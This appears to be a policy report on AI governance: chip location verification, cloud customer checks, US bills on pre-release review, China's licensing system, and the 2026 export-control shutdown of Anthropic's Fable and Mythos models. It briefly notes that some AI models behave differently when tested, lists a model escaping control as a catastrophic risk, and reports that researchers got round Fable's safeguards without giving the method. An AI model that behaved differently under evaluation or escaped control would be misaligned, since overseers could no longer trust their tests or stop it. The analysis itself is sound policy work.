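Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so in one millisecond it can go out 100 kilometres and come back. If the reply takes t milliseconds, the chip is at most about 100 × t kilometres away. (Radio signals are faster than light in fibre, so a landmark that wanted to be strict would use 150.)

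Suppose that a company says its chip is in Singapore. A landmark there gets a reply from the chip in 4 milliseconds, which puts the chip within 400 kilometres. The chip cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A reply after 40 milliseconds would prove very little, because the chip could be in Shenzhen or on a slow connection in Singapore. A smuggler can delay a reply but not speed it up, so a distant chip cannot pass for a near one. Using several landmarks narrows the area further, because the chip must be within the calculated distance of each one.

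Every millisecond of delay in network equipment adds 100 kilometres to the circle's radius, so landmarks have to be fairly close to the data centres. AI Frontiers estimates that fewer than 500 landmarks would be needed worldwide and says existing chips would need only an update to their firmware (built-in software). IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* likewise found that a software-only system would be feasible and relatively cheap, costing under $1 million to set up.

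The calculation assumes that the reply comes from the chip. Someone who extracts the chip's secret key can put it in an ordinary computer in Singapore, which will answer every ping while the chip is used in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising each GPU by its hardware characteristics instead of by a key. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests, and a working system would have to distinguish hundreds of thousands of chips or more.

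A smuggler can also disconnect the chip. The landmark then can't be used to locate it, but the lack of a response is a reason to investigate, provided that somebody has a list of the chips that should respond. IAPS therefore recommends combining pings with a central chip registry. Al Ramiah and colleagues go further and propose a worldwide registry that follows chips from the factory through every later owner, so that governments could find anyone assembling enough of them for a forbidden training run. That would require the cooperation of every country with a large stock of chips, including those that US export controls target.

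### What location checks can and cannot do

The most thorough assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, which Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen wrote for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in September 2026. It compares methods of tracking chips by their verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Pings and physical inspections came out best. Alternatives such as video inspections, mail inspections and inventory software did worse, presumably because the owner of the chips controls much of the evidence. Pings cost less than inspections as the number of chips grows, so CSET favours a central ping system with a few inspections to follow up leads.

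CSET wants one body to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. Otherwise each seller could assume that the next one was keeping track. The responsible body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. An independent organisation certified by BIS would run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Companies could choose their own method at first, and BIS could impose a single one after a trial period.

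CSET describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial", which is more cautious than the estimate from IAPS. Besides running a few hundred servers, which may well be cheap, someone has to keep the records current and investigate chips that fail to respond. CSET expects such a system to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that the method has serious, neglected shortcomings.

CSET estimates that pings can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That distance corresponds to about a third of a millisecond. This is precise enough to show which country a chip is in, except near borders, but not which of two neighbouring data centres. Location also does not reveal who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects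 that a GPU in Singapore might run cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China.

This second weakness lets people in China rent chips in other countries despite export controls. It is a worse problem for AI safety, because the registry would not flag a dangerous model in a permitted country. Officials can use a chip registry to identify which buildings to inspect, but they need another way to find out what the chips there are running.

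### The Chip Security Act

The main American proposal to require location checks is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to let people reliably verify whether a chip has been illegally diverted, but only "to the maximum extent practicable". Hardware, software and physical measures would all qualify, as would periodic audits of the buyer's site.

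Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, so a smuggler might have time to move the evidence. Rehman also objects to the delay. The original bill gave the department 180 days for the first requirement. The March version also allows two years to assess stronger mechanisms and two more to require them, so they could come four years after the Act passes. A further rule, due within a year, would make companies report to BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, or when there is evidence of tampering.

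The March text would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to record the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. If the department kept no such record, the Act would create scattered checks but no registry. CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the Act, argues that the government's limited role protects against surveillance, because companies would hold the location data and notify officials only of credible evidence of diversion or tampering. It adds that the Act does not require kill switches. The drawback is that no single office could see where all the chips are. CSET recommends giving one body roughly that ability.

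In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the tracking requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic representative who co-sponsored the Act, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", though he said they never put it in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the interview. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

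Foster has a stake in the matter, but Nvidia's later conduct supports the account. On 30 November the company announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its location-checking tool. The tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia has not given a starting date or explained what happens to a company that declines. It was hard to call the bill "infeasible" when it accepts audits and asks only for what is practicable. "Untested" is fairer, since a tool that works for cooperative customers may still fail against a government willing to take chips apart.

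The Act's prospects soon improved. On 8 December 2026 the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee published the text of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The text includes the Chip Security Act and requires a security mechanism for exported data-centre AI chips, according to the South Korean newspaper Busan Ilbo's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026). As of 9 December the bill still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature. Even if the Act becomes law, it will cover only exported chips, so it will give officials no record of the large data centres inside the United States.

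### Identity checks on cloud customers

Someone who cannot buy chips may be able to rent them. Several governments and researchers therefore want cloud providers to establish who rents large amounts of computing power, as banks must do with their customers. Ansari describes checks on a customer's identity, owners and stated purpose. Providers already record most of the data needed to measure usage, such as the number and type of chips and the hours of use, because they bill for it. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI imposed identity checks on foreign customers of American providers, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

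In November 2026 BIS introduced a stricter rule. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to an overseas data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres and exporters must investigate their customers, including indirect owners. Customer records alone would not prevent any shipments, but under this rule they determine whether a shipment is legal.

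The limit is 12 million points of processing performance, and data centres already above it have until 17 February 2027, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, scores about 15,800 points on the standard US measure, so the limit equals about 760 of them. At 40% of their top speed, 760 H100s would need about a year to perform 10^25 operations. The rule therefore seriously hinders anyone who wants to train a frontier model, but it does much less to stop someone from running one they already have, because a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fit in the memory of 16 H100s.

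Someone who only wants to run a model can also divide the work among providers more easily than someone training one. A training run needs fast connections between its chips, but separate copies of a finished model do not have to communicate. A customer could rent 16 chips from each of ten companies under ten names, and each company would see a small, unremarkable account. Providers would have to pool their records to notice the pattern, but the usage data that Ansari describes stay with each provider.

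Private companies have started keeping such records too. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that Nvidia now wants neoclouds to hand over lists of their customers, with the capacity each one needs, before it allocates any chips. Nvidia can enforce this more easily than most regulators could, because demand for its chips exceeds supply. But it also learns much about its customers' business, and nobody outside the company can check how it uses the lists. The Cloud Security Act, a milder bill from June 2026, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department (IANS, 2026, *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act*).

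All of these rules concern who the customer is and which country its owners are in, not whether its model has passed a safety test. A government could add a safety-test requirement, but the cloud provider would then need a way to confirm which model was running on its chips.

### Which of the five cases a registry reaches

Registries are most useful for models that are still in internal use. If the duty to register depends on the size of the training run rather than on release, officials can learn about a model while only its developer has access to it, and can ask for its test results. Registration adds less when a law-abiding company's model fails its tests, because officials already know about the company. The entry might record the failure, but stopping the release would require a separate power.

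Chip records and customer checks are the only registries with much effect on a developer abroad, and only while that developer depends on American chips. Registries can do little about published or stolen weights. The register would name the original developer, which could help a court decide whom to blame, but it would not identify the people running copies. A small model on a gaming computer would not appear in any record in the table unless it ran as an agent and tried to use a service that required identification.

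## Approval before release

Many proposals for "pre-release review" would let officials review a dangerous model but not stop its release, and others would let them stop it only in an emergency.

### Four powers over a release

Suppose that a company plans to launch a model on 1 June. A law could give officials four different powers over the launch:

1. Notification: the company must tell officials about the model and perhaps hand over its own test results.
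2. Examination: officials, or evaluators they approve, can test the model themselves, but the company may launch whatever they find.
3. Delay: the company must wait for a set period or until the evaluators finish. After that it may launch, even if the results are bad.
4. Refusal: officials can keep the model off the market for as long as they consider it unsafe.

Officials' power to block a release can take the form of a licence, which makes the launch illegal until they approve it, or a veto, which leaves it legal unless they forbid it. The results are the same if officials always decide in time. If they are overworked, a licence keeps safe models off the market, while a veto lets unsafe ones be released.

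The weaker powers are still useful. Bad test results can warn customers, and a delay gives software owners time to repair flaws before a model that can find them becomes widely available. But neither will stop a company determined to launch. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which amounts to notification.

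### The comparison with drugs and aircraft

The usual argument for a licence is the one Russell put to the Senate: providers of drugs and aircraft must show that their products are safe before selling them, so AI developers should too. It has four premises:

1. The product can do serious harm that its users cannot detect beforehand.
2. The provider can show, by an agreed measure, that the product is safe enough.
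3. The product people use is the one that officials approved.
4. Review prevents more harm than it causes by delaying or refusing good products.

The first premise holds at least as well for AI as for drugs. A patient who takes a drug gets both the benefit and the risk, but the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have used the model. Customers therefore have too little reason to demand models that are safe for other people.

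The second premise is the weakest. American aviation guidance accepts a catastrophic failure only if it is expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and drug companies run trials that compare treated and untreated patients. AI has no equivalent. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that officials sort nuclear facilities into hazard categories, each with its own required safeguards, while AI developers write their own rules. It proposes that government agencies publish a common hazard scale for AI within six months. That deadline seems optimistic. Khan (2026) observes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, there was still no settled definition of the incidents it covers.

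The lack of a measure does not rule out requiring approval, however. Congress first required drug companies to show that their products were safe in 1938, after a medicine made with a toxic solvent killed more than 100 people. Researchers published the first modern randomised drug trial, of streptomycin for tuberculosis, ten years later. In the meantime, officials relied on animal tests and doctors' reports. An AI regulator could likewise start with crude tests and improve them, although some AI models, unlike drugs, behave differently when they are being tested.

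The third premise holds for a pill but not for an AI model, which its developer may retrain, connect to new tools or release with looser filters within weeks of approval. Aircraft designs change too, and regulators can miss the significance of a change, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the certification to Boeing's own employees, and its officials did not fully understand how powerful the new flight-control software had become. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. A law on AI approval therefore has to specify which changes require a new review. Reviewing every change would delay even safety fixes, but developers allowed to decide for themselves would have an incentive to describe large changes as small.

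The fourth premise depends on how common dangerous models are. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 new frontier models would cause a disaster costing $1 trillion, and that review catches half of them. Review then prevents an average of $500 million in damage per model. Suppose also that, over a useful life of one year, each model is worth $10 billion more to its users than the model it replaces. A 45-day delay costs users about $1.2 billion, and wrongly refusing 2% of models costs another $200 million on average. On these figures, review does more harm than good. If 1 model in 100 is dangerous, the benefit rises to $5 billion and review is clearly worthwhile.

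Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. Review should still be strictest before a developer publishes a model's weights, because the developer cannot recall them afterwards but can correct and resubmit a model that officials wrongly refused.

### When reviewers miss the deadline

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law, also called *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, to evaluate the most capable models before release. Khan identifies two weaknesses: CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could launch anyway if CAISI did not finish by the deadline.

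For example, suppose the deadline is 60 days and CAISI has one team, which needs 45 days to test each model. If two companies submit models on the same day, the team finishes the first on day 45 and has 15 days left for the second, a third of the time it needs. The second company can then launch a model that nobody outside the company has properly tested. A company that wanted to avoid full testing could deliberately submit its model during a busy week.

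American drug law once had a similar defect. Under the 1938 Act, an application to sell a new drug took effect after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide off the US market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. In 1962 Congress required companies to wait for the FDA's approval, however long it took.

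Kelsey succeeded because the FDA could reject an application, which CAISI could not do under the blueprint. Removing the deadline would solve this problem, but an agency with too few staff could then hold up every model indefinitely. A reasonable compromise would be to let the evaluator extend the deadline if it has found signs of serious danger or if the developer was slow to give access.

### The FRONTIER Act

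Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, are the lead sponsors of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) dates its referral to House committees to 23 July. The July text, which Trahan proposed to revise in November, sets duties according to the developer's size:

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new or substantially modified model by the time of release. It must also report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
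- A developer with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years must also publish and follow a safety framework, register its owners and hire an outside auditor every year.
- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years must also retain an evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department.

According to the think tank FAI, the outside auditor certifies that a developer has followed its own framework, while the licensed outside evaluator judges whether the developer's safety practices are adequate. A company could therefore pass the audit by faithfully following a poor framework.

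Licensed evaluation would work as follows:

1. The evaluator gets access to the developer's unredacted records, staff and systems, including those for models in internal use.
2. At least every six months, it sends a report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, listing weaknesses and recommending corrections.
3. The developer has 14 days to describe its response, and the evaluator has another seven to give an opinion on whether the response is adequate.
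4. If the evaluator finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The evaluator cannot stop a release, and its six-month schedule is not tied to launches. If a new model invalidates an earlier favourable finding, the evaluator must report this within seven days of reaching that conclusion, but customers may already be using the model by then. The Commerce Department can order an extra assessment after a substantial modification, such as adding a feature or publishing the weights.

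The standard of adequacy is also fairly weak, because the developer only has to reduce risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. On a simple reading, a model with $500 billion in expected benefits would pass even with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, because the expected damage would be only $100 billion. Drug regulators also weigh benefits against risks, but the patient who takes the risk is usually the one who stands to benefit.

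The evaluator may also lack independence, since the developer chooses it. The bill calls for rules on conflicts of interest. It also requires the department to revoke an evaluator's licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the evaluator had warned the developer and recommended adequate corrections. This is a strong incentive in principle, but officials may hesitate to close an evaluator if only two or three exist. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that because no independent private market for such work exists yet, the government should do the evaluations at first and approve any private evaluators later. Khan adds that with only about five frontier companies to assess, a government-run system could be faster as well as more independent. Government evaluation seems the better arrangement for the first few years.

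The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The Act defines an imminent risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". This may cover a present risk of a disaster that is still some way off, though a court might read the words more strictly.

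The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment, without prior notice if the danger leaves no time for it. The order lasts at most 45 days. The company has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide. The Secretary bears the burden of justifying the order. If both sides use all their time, the decision comes on day 40, leaving the Secretary five days to issue a final order before the provisional one expires. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed on a new finding. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators can go to prison for up to 10 years.

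The order also covers modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so the company cannot evade it through distillation. But the bill gives the government only a veto, which officials can use only if they learn of the danger in time. OpenAI took a week to learn of the July breach of Hugging Face, so its report under the bill's 72-hour rule could have arrived ten days after the breach. The Secretary would then have needed evidence that the model could cause harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

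### Other American proposals

In November 2026 three members of Congress released an outline of a second House bill, the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks, and provide emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to Representative Sara Jacobs's office in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). It would let states adopt stronger rules, while the FRONTIER Act would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The sponsors were still seeking advice on the text. A third House bill, sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*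 (2026).

In September, opponents in Congress blocked another bill, which would have created an AI Safety Board and given it 45 days of access to models. This would have let the board examine models, but it could also have delayed their release if developers had to wait until the 45 days were over.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a broader bill that would give developers a duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of certain models it judges unsafe. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that companies could challenge such a decision in federal court, and that the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, wrote on 10 September that senators might introduce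 a bill the following week, but no text was public as of 14 September.

Anthropic has proposed two versions of a federal power to block AI models. In June 2026, according to Khan, it called for FAA-style testing, with the government able to block or reverse the deployment of models that fail. The draft bill it was circulating in October is narrower. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), which follows a Politico report, the power would apply to models that pose an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. Companies could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

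Anthropic told reporters that the draft is aligned with its June framework. As described, the two differ considerably, because a model can fail a safety test without threatening an imminent disaster. Requiring a judge's order protects companies from political interference but takes time, and the delay could be harmful in the emergencies the draft is meant for. Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act would each make its own procedure the only way for federal officials to suspend a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. This might rule out improvised measures such as the export controls that interrupted access to two Anthropic models in June.

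The strictest American bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers could not put an advanced system on the market until it met the programme's safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). One of the bill's stated purposes is to give Congress the data it needs to regulate AI, so developers would have to pass tests while officials were still learning what to test.

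| Proposal or law | Strongest power over a release | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | Notification | The model launches |
| OpenAI's June blueprint | Examination, with a delay | The model launches at the deadline |
| FRONTIER Act | Emergency veto by the Secretary of Commerce | The model launches |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Emergency veto | The model launches |
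| Anthropic's October draft | Emergency veto by a judge | The model launches |
| Senate negotiations | Power to block, extent undecided | Undecided |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Licence | The model stays off the market |
| China's filing system | Licence | The model stays off the market |

### China's filing system

China has run a licensing system for generative AI since August 2023, although the official term for it, *bei'an*, means "filing". It applies to services for the public that can influence opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most chatbots. A company first assesses its own model against a national standard. It then submits the results, its test questions and its list of blocked keywords to the provincial branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China. Local officials run their own tests and pass the application to the national office. If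 that office accepts it, the service gets a filing number and can launch.

The technical standard that regulators began using in 2024 lists 31 kinds of risk and requires at least 90% of a model's answers to random samples of test questions to be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse and no more than 5% of those it is supposed to answer, so a company cannot pass by making its model refuse everything.

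China's Cyberspace Administration had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 600 by November 2025. Businesses that build an application on an approved model need only a simpler registration. Start-ups such as Zhipu and Baichuan were among the first to receive approval, alongside Baidu. A government can therefore run a licensing system for hundreds of AI services without closing the market to newcomers.

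However, the system shows much less about whether officials can license models for catastrophic risk. The first risks on the list concern political content. A keyword list is a reasonable way to block forbidden topics, but not to prevent a model from escaping control. A 90% pass rate would also be far too low for dangerous abilities, where one failure could be catastrophic. The rules do not cover models that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad, which suggests that their main purpose is to control what the Chinese public reads.

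### The case against approval

Opponents argue that requiring approval favours large companies. Much of the cost of a review is the same for every developer. A $20 million review would take up 0.2% of a developer's budget if it spends $10 billion, but 2% if it spends $1 billion. Large companies also help to write the rules, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done, and their testing methods are likely to become the official ones. Khan calls the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint a "tollbooth" for start-ups about to reach the frontier.

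The FRONTIER Act would protect start-ups by requiring licensed evaluation only of developers that have spent at least $10 billion. But a company that has spent $5 billion can presumably build a dangerous model too, so the exemption helps competition but reduces safety. The government could avoid this trade-off by paying for the reviews itself. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so the cost would be small compared with the damage the bills aim to prevent.

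Delay can do serious harm when a model has urgent uses. A model that finds software flaws can help defenders repair them, and every week of review leaves those flaws open to attackers who have other tools. Foreign competitors may not have to wait at all, although Chinese companies need approval to launch a chatbot at home, which weakens the argument about competition with China. Officials could reduce the harm from delay by testing a model while its developer is still testing it, and by letting selected defenders use it early.

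The hardest objection to answer is that there is no agreed measure of safety. Without one, officials may refuse models arbitrarily or for political reasons, and companies cannot know in advance what will satisfy them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that countries and American states still disagree on key definitions and on which developers to cover. Written reasons and court review, both included in the FRONTIER Act, would limit abuse, but judges would have no settled standard either and might defer to the officials.

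Khan also warns that Congress could override state laws before the federal system works. The FRONTIER Act gives developers a year to publish their safety frameworks, but does not delay the clause that overrides state law. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the bill's longer predecessor the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would have overridden so many state AI laws. In September a coalition including ARI (2026) asked the Senate to let states go further than Congress. The coalition also wanted the government to set binding standards, and independent evaluators to examine models before both internal and external deployment.

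Standards for frontier models are still uncertain, which is a strong argument against licensing every one now. It is a weak argument against compulsory examination, because officials would develop better standards by testing real models. Congress could start with government examination and a veto, then require a licence for particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons, once evaluators have tests they trust. An emergency threshold as high as 50 casualties seems too strict for the veto, because there may be no evidence that a model can do that much harm until it has done it.

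### Approval in the five test cases

Requiring approval is most useful when a law-abiding company wants to release a model that fails its tests. A licensing requirement would automatically block the release, whereas the FRONTIER Act would allow it unless the failure indicated an imminent catastrophe.

Whether an approval rule covers a model used only inside a company depends largely on the rule's wording. A licence required only for a product launch would not affect such a model. The FRONTIER Act defines "deploy" as making a model available to third parties, but its provisions on licensed evaluators and emergency orders also cover internal use.

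A refusal comes too late once the weights are public. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them, but not a stranger who has already downloaded the weights. A foreign developer can ignore a refusal unless it wants to sell in the country that issued it.

The FRONTIER Act would not cover capable models below its threshold of 10^26 operations, even if they became dangerous, because the Commerce Department could raise the threshold but not lower it.

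## How the United States restricted model releases in 2026

In June 2026, before most of these bills existed, the US government took two commercial AI models off the market. The Commerce Department sent their developer a letter under existing export control law, and users worldwide lost access. The episode is useful evidence of how fast a government can stop a deployment and of the drawbacks of doing so.

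### A voluntary order

In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The White House began to consider reviewing such models before release. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that in May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, compared the idea to the FDA's approval of drugs.

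The order that President Trump signed on 2 June was much milder. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires officials to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

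The order adds that nothing in this section authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite the section as the source of a licensing power, but the clause does not rule out restricting releases under other powers. Another section preserves every power that agencies already have by law, including the Commerce Department's power over exports.

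### The shutdown of Fable and Mythos

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against hacking requests, and gave a small group of organisations Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for defensive work. The US and British governments had reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to the think tank CEPA.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way round Fable's safeguards. Rasser writes that Amazon's chief executive reportedly took the findings to the Treasury Secretary. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, says the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports both this account and Anthropic's, which is that a tester had found a narrow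 trick that exposed a few minor flaws.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could use either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The law firm Spencer Fane says in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

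### How export law reached access to a model

The letter depended on four legal claims:

1. The model is "technology" under the Export Administration Regulations, the rules on what American companies may send abroad.
2. Giving someone access to the model "releases" that technology to them.
3. Releasing technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export.
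4. The Commerce Department can require a licence for an export by privately informing the exporter. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation.

The rule on deemed exports is well established, and the Commerce Department has regularly used private "is informed" letters to restrict sales of chips to China. But it had never applied either to the use of an AI model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which held that using cloud software remotely is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The bill would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

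Someone who uses Fable sees its answers but never its weights. The government's best reply is probably that a foreign laboratory could use those answers for distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing Fable to ordinary software. The regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer executes, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The article argues that the possibility of distillation likewise should not make a chat session a controlled release.

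Rozenshtein considers a narrower theory, under which an individual answer counts as technology if it contains information needed to build a controlled item, such as a cyberweapon. This theory would justify blocking dangerous answers. To justify blocking all access, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters did not work, which was in dispute.

The letter was also much broader than the rule it cited, which concerns military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The letter's licence requirement also covered Canadian civilians. Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Congress has exempted decisions under the export control statute from the usual judicial review of agency action, so challengers have few other arguments. The department lifted the controls a week after the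 suit was filed.

### How the restrictions ended

Lutnick lifted the controls in two stages. In a letter of 26 June, he allowed organisations on an approved list to use Mythos 5 again, and included their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed restricted, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). In a second letter, on 30 June, he removed the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

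In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these promises or circumstances change. Spencer Fane notes that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing them and gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

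Anthropic also trained a new filter. Its post *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the filter blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. The post also describes an experiment that weakens the case for the shutdown. Anthropic gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models, and several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. Fable had shown how to exploit only one of the flaws, and every model tested could produce the same demonstration, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

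Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, though more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated. The experiment shows that the examples in the report were not especially dangerous, but it is weaker evidence about what a determined attacker could have done with the same technique on harder targets.

### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI restricted its next model, GPT-5.6, without receiving such an order. On 26 June it launched the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had requested this and that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The request followed concerns from two White House offices, and officials were to approve customers case by case, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security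 concerns*. The criteria for approval were not public.

On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the action against Anthropic two weeks earlier made it unrealistic for OpenAI to refuse the government's request. That is plausible, but OpenAI may have agreed anyway, since it was already discussing the launch with officials and wanted their help in reaching a wider market. Either way, the government delayed the general release of a frontier model by at least 12 days just by asking.

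### The secret framework and the public accord

The White House finished the voluntary framework by the order's August deadline but did not publish it. An official told Axios that the administration did not have to broadcast material just because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) describes parts of the text, citing people briefed on it. The framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. During the 30-day review, the models would be kept in high-security storage, with limits on employees' access and a log of everyone who used them.

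Companies that were not invited to the August meetings could not learn which rules might apply to their next models. Smaller laboratories complained about this, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to publish the framework, in a letter released by ARI (2026). It was still secret when Conner (2026) reviewed it on 13 October in *The Many Open Questions*.

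On 29 September Trump signed a public accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. The companies agreed to set up strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to assess them, and have a committee of each company's board read the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that about ten people would watch over it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). None of the reported terms lets the auditor or the ten overseers stop a release, so the export control letter remained the government's strongest tool.

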